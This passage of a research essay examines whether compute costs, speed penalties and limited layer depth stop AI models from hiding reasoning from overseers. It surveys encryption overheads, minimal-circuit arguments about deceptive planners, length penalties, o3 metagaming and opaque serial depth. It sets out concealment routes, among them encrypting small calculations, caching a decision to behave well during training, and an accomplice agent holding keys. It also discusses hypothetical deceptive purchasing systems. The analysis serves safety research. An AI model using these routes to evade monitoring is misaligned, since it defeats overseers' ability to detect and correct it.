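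Among public techniques, the review covered several kinds of homomorphic encryption, as well as methods for sharing secrets or computing jointly, which are useful only to several cooperating agents. It also covered differential privacy, which adds noise to data to protect individuals, but the author thought this unlikely to help. All of these techniques had overheads of more than a hundredfold. The author concluded that even a moderately effective penalty on computation would probably rule them out, and added that they are also complicated, so a training process that favoured simple models would disfavour them too.

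The author called the essay's arguments "somewhat uncertain" and stressed that the conclusion depended on the state of cryptography in 2022. The claim about unpublished techniques has held up least well, because the lattice results of November 2026 showed that AI models can now do original research in cryptography. Such research still takes a great deal of reasoning, so an overseer who can read that reasoning has a good chance of noticing the research.

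### Overheads measured in 2025 and 2026

The hundredfold figure was, if anything, generous to the model. Kun's measurements include comparisons between the same small models with and without encryption:

| Model and hardware | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud detector, both on one CPU thread | 2 seconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 4,000 |
| Recommender, both on a CPU | 5 minutes | 10 milliseconds | 30,000 |
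| Recommender, encrypted on a GPU, unencrypted on a CPU | 0.5 seconds | 10 milliseconds | 50 |

The figure of 50 is the least informative of these because the encrypted version ran on a much faster chip. The figure of 4,000 comes from a fair comparison but an easy case, since the fraud detector is small enough to need no bootstrapping. *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025) cites a slowdown of more than 100,000-fold on CPUs. *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) measured increases in energy use of up to 100,000-fold and doubts that the method can ever approach the efficiency of the ordinary encryption used on the web.

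For language models, progress has been fast. In February 2026, *Cachemir* (2026) reported 1.61 minutes per token for an encrypted Llama model with 8 billion weights. On 30 November, the company Belfort released Bel-0, an encrypted version of a similar Llama model. Bel-0 runs on eight Nvidia B200 chips (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*) and generates 1.7 tokens per second, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. That is more than 150 times as fast as *Cachemir*, though on different hardware.

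Belfort says only that Bel-0 is much slower than the unencrypted model. Assuming, as a rough guess, that one of its chips could generate 500 tokens a second for a single user without encryption, the overhead $k$ would be about 2,400. The company hopes that by 2029 dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. Even then, $k$ could be large, because the comparison is with the cost of owning computers.

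These figures come from specialists who wrote software for the chips they were using. A model that encrypted part of its thinking within its own layers would have to imitate exact arithmetic on very large numbers with a neural network's approximate arithmetic. That would probably take far more computation. The measured overheads apply more directly to a model that writes a separate program and runs it.

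### How much reasoning has to be hidden

A large overhead rules out encrypting everything, but a model might need to hide only a little. Suppose the whole process takes $C$ operations in the open, and the model hides a fraction $f$ of that work at overhead $k$. The open part costs $(1-f)C$ and the hidden part costs $kfC$, so the total cost is multiplied by

$$1 + f(k-1).$$

With $k = 100$, hiding 1 percent of the work nearly doubles the cost, while hiding 0.1 percent adds about 10 percent. Larger overheads move the point at which concealment becomes expensive:

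| Share of work hidden | $k$ = 100 | $k$ = 4,000 | $k$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9 | 401 | 10,001 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 41 | 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 1.10 | 5.0 | 101 |
| 0.001% | 1.001 | 1.04 | 2.0 |

If an overseer would notice or penalise a 10 percent rise in compute, a model that needs 4,000 times as much compute to work in encrypted form could hide about one part in 40,000 of its work. If it needs 100,000 times as much, it could hide one part in a million.

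Even a fraction that small can be a lot of computation in a large model. Kun's fraud detector passes 82 numbers describing a card payment through layers of 128, 64 and 2 units, which requires about 19,000 multiplications. A language model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token. If the purchasing system had a forgery detector of the same size as Kun's and ran it under encryption at every token, $f$ would be about 2.4 in a million. This would add less than 1 percent to the total computation at an overhead of 4,000, and about 24 percent at 100,000. But the system would need the detector only once per contract. If it wrote 2,000 tokens for each contract, even the higher overhead would add about 0.01 percent.

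The review's argument is therefore strong against a model that does much of its planning under encryption, but weak against one that hides a small calculation with large consequences. A model might need only a small calculation to recognize that Supplier X's certificates are forged. Working out how to keep a team of investigators from discovering the forgery for a year would take much more, and doing that under encryption could require a prohibitive amount of computation.

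A network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic per token whether or not some of it is encrypted. Hidden work would therefore not slow the network down, but it would use capacity that could have gone to the task. If this lowered the model's score, training would discourage the hidden work even without an explicit penalty on computation. A loss of 0.01 percent would probably be too small for training to correct.

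### Where the key is kept

Homomorphic encryption protects data from a machine that doesn't have the key. That suits a customer who distrusts a server, but a model hiding its reasoning has to use the result itself. Kun describes the same difficulty with fingerprint checks. A server can compare encrypted fingerprints without decrypting them, but the result is also encrypted, so the server can't use it to decide whether to let the person in. If the purchasing system reached an encrypted verdict on Supplier X, something would have to decrypt the verdict before it could affect the contract.

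If the model holds the key, an overseer who can read its whole state can in principle copy the key and decrypt everything. Belfort's preview shows the effect of an exposed key. All its users share one secret key, and the company has published the number used to generate it, so anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can decrypt it. Belfort warns people to use the preview only with test data.

The overseer still has to find the key. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits. If the key were a run of 256 consecutive bits among them, and the overseer knew the scheme, testing every starting position at a million per second would take about 36 hours. But the network might instead store the key in pieces or recompute it whenever it was needed, and the overseer would then have to reverse-engineer that part of the network. This could be very hard, but no theorem guarantees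 that it is. Once the key is inside the process, concealment depends on the network being hard to understand, as it would without encryption.

The commenter who raised this point in an online discussion first argued that a good enough tool could always detect encryption, then either find the key and read the contents or reject the model. They soon withdrew the argument after imagining an AI that runs the tool on itself and uses encryption exactly when the tool reports that it doesn't. The tool is wrong about this AI whatever it reports, so no tool can be right about every possible program.

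The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, but it is less of a problem for an overseer than the commenter supposed. The AI has to run the entire tool as part of its own computation. If the tool takes a trillion steps, an overseer can defeat this trick by rejecting any process that uses that many. The overseer could also keep the tool's settings secret, or allow it to return "not sure" and refuse to deploy the model in that case. The proof rules out a perfect detector for all programs, and an overseer checking one model does not need one.

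A model could keep its key from being read by obfuscating the program that uses it. A standard way to obfuscate a large program is to run it under homomorphic encryption and obfuscate only the part that checks and decrypts the result. This requires all the computation of homomorphic encryption, plus that of the obfuscated part, which takes much more computation per step.

Supplier X's AI agent could also hold the key, decrypt the purchasing system's results and send back instructions. The overseer would then find no key in the purchasing system, but the system would depend on an accomplice, and the overseer could see messages passing between them. Belfort says that encryption in its own service hides a request's contents from the server, but not its existence, time, size or network address. The manufacturer could forbid its purchasing system from exchanging messages that nobody at the company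 can read.

### Noticing encryption without reading it

An overseer may be able to notice encrypted computation without decrypting it, because well-encrypted values look random and computing on them can require very large keys. Bel-0 needs about 45 gigabytes of special keys for each secret key. That is nearly three times the size of the language model itself, assuming each of its 8 billion weights takes two bytes. Kun thinks applications that avoid bootstrapping might need only one gigabyte. A small hidden detector could need even less, but it would have to perform exact arithmetic on large numbers, which would be unusual during a purchasing decision.

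The overhead also helps with detection because the same reasoning takes up more of the network when it is encrypted. The 2022 review assumed that tools could recognise cryptography in some fraction $p$ of a model's operation. If a hidden computation occupies $m$ separate places, and the tools cover each one independently with probability $p$, the chance of detecting at least one is $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p$ at one half, this is 50 percent for a computation in one place and 99.9 percent for one spread over ten. A large $k$ can therefore give an overseer some protection even when nothing penalises the extra computation.

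Ordinary activations, like encrypted ones, are hard to read. An overseer who flagged every pattern that resembled noise might flag most of the network, and false alarms would far outnumber real detections. Detection would work much better if the overseer understood well what the rest of the network was doing.

Ordinary training also seems unlikely to produce an encrypted computation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already works slightly better, but an encryption scheme with one wrong step returns nonsense, so a half-built scheme has no advantage to strengthen. Kaneko's experiments, in which models failed to learn cryptographically hard trigger rules, also suggest this. A capable model that chose to write an encrypted program would not face this obstacle, since software for converting trained models into encrypted form already exists. But an overseer can inspect such a program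 before it runs and refuse to run it.

### Hiding without encryption

The 2022 review also claimed that hiding a computation in plain sight, without cryptography, appears to be impossible. If so, a model could avoid being readable only by incurring the overhead of encrypted computation. The author gave no argument for the claim, and inferred from it only that strong enough inspection tools should in principle be able to detect something like a built-in check for whether training has ended.

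The claim is true for an inspector with unlimited time, but unlimited time would also let the inspector break the encryption. Nobody has proved the claim for an inspector with realistic limits on time. Thomas Read's backdoored formula, which looks normal at every gate, is evidence against the strongest version of the claim because it uses no cryptography.

Real overseers are much more limited than either inspector, and most of the concealment described so far, such as praising Supplier X's "administrative efficiency", used no encryption and little or no extra computation. If such a disguise has an overhead of 1.01, a model can disguise all its reasoning ($f = 1$) with 1 percent more computation. Doing the same reasoning in encrypted form, at the overhead Kun measured for the fraud detector, would take 4,000 times as much computation as doing it openly.

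## Whether selecting for speed removes deceptive reasoning

Even a 1 percent overhead would matter if training always selected the system that did the job with the least computation. Deceptive reasoning takes some computation whether or not the system encrypts it, because the system has to detect that someone is checking and decide to behave well for now. Strong enough selection for less computation might therefore remove the deceptive reasoning itself.

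### The smallest circuit for a task

Christiano stated this hope as a conjecture in *Open question* (2018). He imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might find what he called a daemon, a system with its own goals that predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it might make "predictions" that serve its goals at the user's expense. Christiano suspected that the fastest way to solve any particular problem does not involve a daemon.

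Christiano made the question precise by asking whether the smallest loop-free circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a daemon. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. For example, a circuit can check that all 64 boxes on a certificate are ticked by using 63 gates that each test whether two bits are both 1. If the gates form a single line, the depth is 63. If they combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, the depth is only 6, but the size is still 63.

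He doubts it because a daemon does needless work. Suppose the purchasing system needs 10,000 gates to rank bids well and another 500 to work out whether it should rank them well, given that the team is watching. During training the answer is always yes, so a circuit with a fixed "yes" in place of those 500 gates would give the same rankings, and it could never switch to ranking badly. The deceptive circuit is therefore not the smallest.

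The argument that selecting for speed removes deceptive reasoning needs an exception for tasks that are about deceivers. A circuit that predicts how Supplier X's agent will bid may have to reproduce the agent's scheming, and in that case no smaller circuit could make the prediction without it.

Obfuscation makes this intuition hard to prove. The natural proof would be a procedure that takes any daemon and builds a smaller circuit that does the same job. If the daemon is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can do this, because none can separate the needless reasoning from the useful work. Christiano concluded that this rules out most of the obvious proof strategies. The conjecture could still be true, because a smaller circuit can exist even if nobody can efficiently derive it from the daemon.

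Circuit size is a much harsher penalty than the formal speed prior, which Abram Demski describes in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018). That prior gives a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps a weight proportional to

$$2^{-(\ell + \log_2 t)} = \frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}.$$

This prior penalizes doubling a program's running time only as much as adding one bit to its length. Suppose an honest purchasing program needs 10,000 bits to describe what the manufacturer wants. A deceptive program stores a simple goal instead and works out what the manufacturer wants each time. Even if this makes it 1,000 times slower, the penalty is only about 10 bits, so it keeps an advantage of nearly 10,000 bits. Demski offered an argument, which he called "very fake", that daemons would not dominate this prior, but the prior clearly gives little protection if deceptive programs are much shorter than honest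 ones.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger answered Christiano in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), mainly by observing that the fastest way to search for an algorithm does not usually find the fastest algorithm. Suppose a search tests candidate programs in a fixed order, using 1,000 operations to test each one. The thousandth candidate is a deceptive planner that takes 10,000 operations to run, and the millionth is an honest rule that takes 100. Finding and running the planner takes 1.01 million operations, compared with about a billion for the honest rule. A penalty on total computation therefore strongly favours stopping at the planner.

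Hubinger turned this observation into a reduction, meaning a proof that if one thing can happen, so can another:

1. Describe each task $M$ as a decision problem, with a set of states, the actions available in each state, the effects of those actions, and a reward. A policy $\pi$ chooses an action in every state, and $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected total reward. A policy is deceptive if some test $C$ detects deceptive behaviour in at least one state.
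2. Take $N$ tasks for which the smallest circuit with a high enough average reward works by searching for a good policy and then running it. Call this circuit $\pi_{\text{learn}}$.
3. Suppose that on one of these tasks, $M_{\text{bad}}$, the policy that $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ finds is deceptive.
4. Merge the tasks into a single task $M^*$. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there. The expected reward on the merged task is then the average over the originals:

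$$J_{M^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{M_i}(\pi).$$

5. A circuit reaches the required reward on $M^*$ exactly when it reaches the required average on the $N$ tasks. The smallest such circuit is therefore still $\pi_{\text{learn}}$. Since $M^*$ contains every state of $M_{\text{bad}}$, the smallest circuit for $M^*$ is deceptive.

Suppose each task is to award contracts for one factory, given its delivery records. Suppose also that a ready-made rule for one factory takes 1,000 gates, while a general learner, which fits a rule to any factory's records and then applies it, takes 2 million. For 100 factories, the ready-made rules take 100,000 gates in total, so the smallest circuit stores them all. For 10,000 factories, they take 10 million, so the smallest circuit uses the learner instead.

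Now suppose the learner keeps the first candidate that fits the records well enough. For one factory, that candidate is a planner with its own goal, which awards contracts sensibly while it expects the team to check. With a few extra gates, the learner could recognise and avoid this planner. But it earns the required reward without them, so the smallest circuit leaves them out and runs the deceptive planner when the merged task presents that factory.

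Hubinger noted that such a circuit is in a sense trying to do the right thing, because it searches for a policy that solves the problem. Its search includes no unnecessary computation, so Christiano's argument does not apply to the circuit.

### Where the premises are weakest

A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception. Every step would still hold if the test $C$ detected a preference for suppliers whose names begin with Q. The proof doesn't require the circuit to perform a search either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks behaves in some way on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves that way. Hubinger agreed that the result could be more general, but replied that the details about search are there to make the assumptions plausible, and that he would be much less confident of them for other properties.

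The argument therefore depends on two premises. The first is that search is the smallest solution to some natural set of tasks, and the second is that the search finds something deceptive on one of those tasks. Hubinger supported the second premise by arguing that fast searches tend to find simple programs, and that the simplest program for a complex task is likely to be a powerful planner with an arbitrary simple goal. He added that this simplicity argument does not straightforwardly apply to real machine learning.

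The premise about search drew more criticism. One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would not contain good policies instead of searching for them. People use machine learning to recognise images because they cannot write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster if someone could find it. If deception is needless computation, then so is a search whose result the circuit could have stored, in the extreme case in a lookup table.

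Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit is not the same as the fastest program. A table covering every possible 40-bit file has about a trillion entries. A program can jump to the entry it needs, but a circuit's size includes the gates for the whole table. His other example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. With enough curves, it is hard to see how a list of answers could beat a general method that moves downhill. The commenter accepted that a table would fail on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of very good shortcuts rather than a learning process. Neither could prove their view. In the factory example, they disagree about how many factories there must be before learning takes fewer gates than ready-made rules, and whether clever rules could share enough gates that this never happens.

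Another critic argued that trained networks may not use internal search even if the smallest circuits do. Training keeps the network's size fixed and tends to favour small weights rather than minimising the number of gates, and search may be an inefficient use of a modern network's layers. The critic thought that a similar reduction could probably be proved for small weights, so the disagreement is again about whether search is the favoured solution. Hubinger also asked whether a speed penalty could guarantee safety, which a single bad case would disprove, while the critic asked what usually happens. Language models learn from examples in their prompts, which shows that networks can acquire learning procedures nobody designed, but not that they search through policies with goals.

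### Passing the preference on

A speed penalty would be safe from Hubinger's counterexample if it also made inner searches prefer fast solutions. He called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Suppose a search tries $n$ candidates, each of which costs $g$ to generate, $e$ to run in a test and $s$ to score, and then spends $w$ running the winner. The total is

$$n(g + e + s) + w.$$

In the earlier example, the winner's 10,000 operations are about 1 percent of the total. A penalty on the total therefore mostly encourages a shorter search and has little effect on what the search finds.

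Ideally, the search that best satisfies a developer's preference would also use that preference to choose among candidates. A researcher looked for such a preference in the summer of 2022, tried several approaches, and reported that roughly none of them worked.

One researcher tried a toy search that runs many programs in parallel and gradually adds longer ones, so that it favours some mixture of short and fast programs. The researcher hoped to find a mixture that would reproduce itself, but small changes to the search made its results and the computation it needed change abruptly and unpredictably.

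A more promising idea was to forbid a circuit from using any gate's output more than once. The subtasks then cannot share gates, so if one part is larger than it needs to be, the whole circuit is too. A preference for small circuits therefore carries over to their parts, but the circuits can become far larger. A circuit can compute $x^{1024}$ by squaring ten times if it can reuse outputs, but needs 1,023 multiplications if it cannot. Under this rule, a learner that handles many factories by reusing one general method would be impractically large.

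The developer could also provide a tool for testing candidates that adds little to the model's measured computation, which would reduce $e$ and $s$ almost to zero. The remaining $ng + w$ would still favor candidates that are easy to generate, which are probably the simple programs that Hubinger worried about. The model might also disguise other computation as tests so that it counts for less.

Another proposal was to have the model write the program its search finds, and to penalise only that program's running time. But a model that already knows the input could solve the problem during the unpenalised search and write a program that merely prints the answer.

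A reply to Christiano's question suggested relying on the evaluator instead. If people understand why a safe search is better, they can score a forecast lower when it came from an unsafe one, and training would then favour safe inner searches. This requires a safe search that performs as well as an unsafe one, and an evaluator who can tell which one the model used. The purchasing team would again depend on a report about the system's reasoning.

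In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger acknowledged that this problem may not be unique to speed, since the simplest search does not necessarily look for the simplest program either. He still doubted that a speed prior alone could solve safety problems, but thought that moving towards one would probably make systems safer.

### Average and maximum penalties

Even without an inner search, the effect of a speed penalty depends on what it measures. Paul Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), compared a penalty on the most computation a program can use for any input with a penalty on the average it uses across the training inputs. Suppose that 90 percent of purchasing decisions are easy, and that a deceptive system does its extra reasoning only on those:

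| | Easy decision | Hard decision | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest system | 10 units | 100 units | 19 units | 100 units |
| Deceptive system | 30 units | 100 units | 37 units | 100 units |

Penalizing the maximum computation per decision does not affect the deception, because the system needs that capacity for hard decisions and can use what is spare on easier ones to deceive. Under a penalty on average computation, the deceptive system's penalty is nearly twice the honest one's, so Colognese preferred penalizing the average.

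He suggested several ways to apply such a penalty to neural networks. A developer could let a small network run repeatedly on each problem and penalise the average number of runs, or attach an output to each layer and reward the network for answering early. A system that is already deceptive might get around the reward for early answers by leaving a crucial step until a late layer, which would give it more layers to use for reasoning.

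Both penalties are much weaker if the system has memory. Suppose an episode normally takes 10 million operations, and working out that it is advantageous to behave well for now takes another 5 million. A system that starts afresh each time needs 50 percent more computation. A system that can store the conclusion and look it up in 100 operations does the 5 million only once. Over 10,000 episodes, its extra computation averages 600 operations per episode, or 0.006 percent. A limit on the maximum doesn't prevent this either, because the system can spread the original calculation over 1,000 episodes and add only 5,000 operations to each.

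Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive model could cache its conclusion about what training rewards. A network can store such things in its weights, so it doesn't need a separate memory. Colognese noted that checks for deception instead increase the computation a deceptive system needs, because it has to get past them. Frequent, varied checks would be harder to handle with one stored answer.

A strong speed penalty can also remove computation that the overseer wants. Hubinger's example is a simulation of balls bouncing in a box. With 100 balls, there are 4,950 pairs that could collide, but if each ball only meets the same six neighbours during training, the fastest program checks just 300 pairs. This program makes no errors in training but misses collisions once the balls mix. Similarly, a purchasing system trained for speed might skip a safety check that had never changed an award. More varied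 training would help, but it can't cover every situation in which a check might matter.

### What developers penalise now

In ordinary training, the developer chooses the network's size in advance rather than searching for the smallest network that works. That choice fixes the amount of arithmetic per token, so it acts roughly as a maximum penalty, with a limit that depends on the developer's budget. Hubinger also argued that the smallest network able to fit its training data tends to perform especially badly on new data, which gives developers a reason to choose larger ones.

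Developers do often penalise the length of written reasoning, because each token costs money. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, describe rewards for short, accurate reasoning as the typical method of making models more efficient. One version, from *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), gives a correct answer the reward

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mu}{d}\right)$$

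and an incorrect answer zero. Here $L$ is the answer's length, including its reasoning, $\mu$ and $d$ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct attempts at the same problem, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a probe, with values between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the average is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 200, a correct answer of 800 tokens earns 0.89 and one of 1,200 earns 0.71.

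A length penalty is close to Colognese's average penalty, except that it applies to tokens rather than the computation behind them. A model can shorten its text by dropping a line of reasoning or by continuing it within its layers without writing it down, and both earn the same reward. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as one reason written reasoning may become less informative.

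Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with three kinds of pressure to shorten their reasoning. To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict the trained model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its written reasoning. The score is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the reasoning closes, so raising accuracy from 70 to 79 percent gives a score of 30 percent. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently. But one method shortened a model's reasoning by 65 percent and slightly improved the score.

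Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a user's views or a misleading hint had changed an answer. The monitor could mostly still do this, except when the reasoning became far shorter. Acknowledging the influence may take only a sentence, so a model can shorten its reasoning without leaving that sentence out.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* found that models trained to be brief were more likely to acknowledge relying on a hint. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) had reported the opposite, but it counted any mention of the hint, while the later paper counted only statements that the answer depended on it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that shortening models' reasoning often made them less safe, more prone to making things up, or worse in other languages.

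One of the small experiments resembles Hubinger's bouncing balls. A model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained only one mistake. At first it checked every word and was right 94 percent of the time. Training with a length penalty then removed some of the honest checking along with the extra words. Accuracy fell to 84 percent, and in half of its failures the model had skimmed whole paragraphs and reported no mistakes.

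None of these experiments started with a deceptive model and tested whether brevity made it honest. The closest evidence comes from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined "metagaming", or reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario, during part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Metagaming also increased in a test about falsifying logs, though the model's reasoning there stayed about the same length.

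Such reasoning is not deceptive in itself, but a deceptive system would need it, and training made it more common. The researchers did not vary a length penalty, so a strong one might have had a different effect. There is also reason to expect this kind of reasoning to survive selection for speed, because it can improve performance and Colognese's argument covers only computation that does not. In Christiano's example, a circuit can skip the question "Should I predict well?" because the answer is always yes. But what a grader will reward differs from task to task, and a model that works it out can score higher.

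*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this more directly on four versions of o3 from the same training run. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a system more likely to reason about its reward. Training reinforces a task-specific habit only on that task, whereas reasoning about the reward helps on every task. The factory example is similar, because one general method comes to need less computation than thousands of separate rules. If the toy model is right, varied training that stops a fast system from learning brittle shortcuts could also encourage it to reason about its grader.

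A model that writes down less metagaming may still be doing it. In the log-falsification test, written metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of responses at the end of that part of training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and falsification almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about its grader.

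## How much thinking can happen without being written down

A model that no longer writes about its grader can go on reasoning about it only if the reasoning fits into the computation between one written token and the next. Long chains of reasoning may not fit. This is the starting point of the strongest practical argument that cost limits hidden reasoning. The cost here is the number of steps that have to happen one after another, rather than the total number of operations. The argument goes as follows:

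1. A dangerous plan takes many steps, and each step needs the result of the one before.
2. A network can take only a limited number of such steps between tokens.
3. To carry out the plan, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results.
4. What it writes means roughly what a human reader would take it to mean.
5. A monitor reads the text and recognises the plan.

The argument doesn't cover short dangerous reasoning, such as noticing the forged certificates and ranking Supplier X first anyway. The purchasing system might also break a long plan into short pieces and keep the results in files and emails, so an overseer would have to find the plan in its actions.

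### Counting layers

Suppose the purchasing system has to find out who ultimately owns Supplier X. Its records give only each company's direct owner, and the chain of owners has 200 links. If each layer looks up one owner, a model with 60 layers can follow 60 links in one run. It then has to write down the name it has reached and continue from there in another run, because the last layer can pass a result back to the first only as text. The 60th, 120th and 180th companies therefore appear in the text, and an overseer who reads it can see where the search is going.

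Reading more tokens at once does not lengthen the chain of sequential steps, because each layer can use only the results computed for other tokens by the layer below. The model can feed only a little information back to its first layer through each token it writes, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this idea into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A system's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and its opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that never passes through something people can read. The researchers want AI systems to have high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, so that the systems can solve hard problems in a way people can follow.

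Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the measure more specific. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and want developers to report the figure for each model. They count as one step any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. For a standard transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the opaque serial depth is then roughly

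$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the list of numbers for each token, $S$ is the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, which takes 12 rounds for 4,096 numbers.

For a model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 4{,}920$ steps. Doubling the length of the lists adds only 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole chain can be about 49 million steps long, but the longest stretch without readable text is still 4,920 steps.

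Sheffield and colleagues found that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). None of the models that reason in text exceeds 17,000 steps, though a recent model, Kimi-K3, has more depth per layer than most. Developers have lengthened reasoning mainly by having models write more, which helps overseers who read the text.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

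Circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem, offers some support for the claim that networks can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah cite a theorem that a simplified kind of transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what fixed-depth threshold circuits can. Each gate in these circuits compares a count of its inputs with a threshold. They also cite a theorem that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers solve inherently serial problems.

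Most complexity theorists believe that no fixed depth is enough to work out the output of logic circuits of every size. A transformer that can write out its steps can evaluate one gate per token, using the results it has already written.

These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they can't be used to determine the size at which a particular 60-layer network fails. Reasoning that takes people many steps also doesn't necessarily need many layers. The search for Supplier X's owner, for example, has a shortcut. In its first layer, a network could find the owner's owner of every company in the records. The next layer could combine those results to jump four links, and the one after that eight. Eight layers would cover 256 links, so the network could follow the whole chain of 200 in a single run without writing down any names. It would use fewer layers but do more work in parallel,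 because it would have to do lookups for every company at every layer.

Sheffield and colleagues note that a shallow circuit can compute any function if the circuit can be exponentially large. Theorists doubt that modest extra width can save much depth in general, so some reasoning probably cannot be shortened by adding a little width. But nobody has shown that planning to deceive an overseer is reasoning of that kind.

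### How much models do without writing

To test how much real models can do without written working, researchers usually require a model to answer each problem immediately. They also estimate how long the problem would take a skilled person. The model's time horizon is the length of problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the problems rather than how long the model thinks.

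GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the longest horizons so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute's December report estimated about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for earlier models.

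*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 31 sets of short-answer tasks, including mathematics, puzzles, science questions and the detection of sabotage. Astra got at least 98 percent of the answers right on several sets, so there were too few hard tasks to find the limit of its ability. A curve fitted to the raw results gave a time horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, and they thought the true figure was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

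A commenter objected that the data didn't support the assumption of total failure. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, so it would be surprising if it could do rather different tasks that take days. The horizons do vary between task sets, from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A single average is a poor guide to any particular kind of thinking, and none of the sets measures planning against an overseer.

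Another commenter argued that even four minutes is long enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model can repeat this thinking any number of times. Someone replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little time for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are moderately competent.

Reliability matters as well as length. With the imaginary tasks included, the problem length at which Astra succeeds 80 percent of the time is only about a minute and a half. If a plan depends on five unwritten pieces of reasoning, each with an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding, the plan works about 3 percent of the time. If each piece is short enough to succeed 80 percent of the time, the plan works about 33 percent of the time. A model could check its work between pieces, but a long check might also have to be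 written down.

Extra depth probably does not explain most of Astra's improvement. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra might still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but its horizon on mathematics is nearly nine times as long as its predecessor's. The comparison is imperfect because the horizon is measured in minutes of human work, which need not rise together with steps of computation. Training can also teach a network to use the same layers better. In its November study, OpenAI found that unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes improve it too.

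In the independent tests, adding 500 tokens of meaningless filler to each question raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77 percent to about 89 percent. The filler gave the model more places to compute in parallel but no more layers. Models can therefore get better at unwritten reasoning even if their depth is limited, and Astra shows that they can improve quickly.

### Reasoning that is necessary but incomplete

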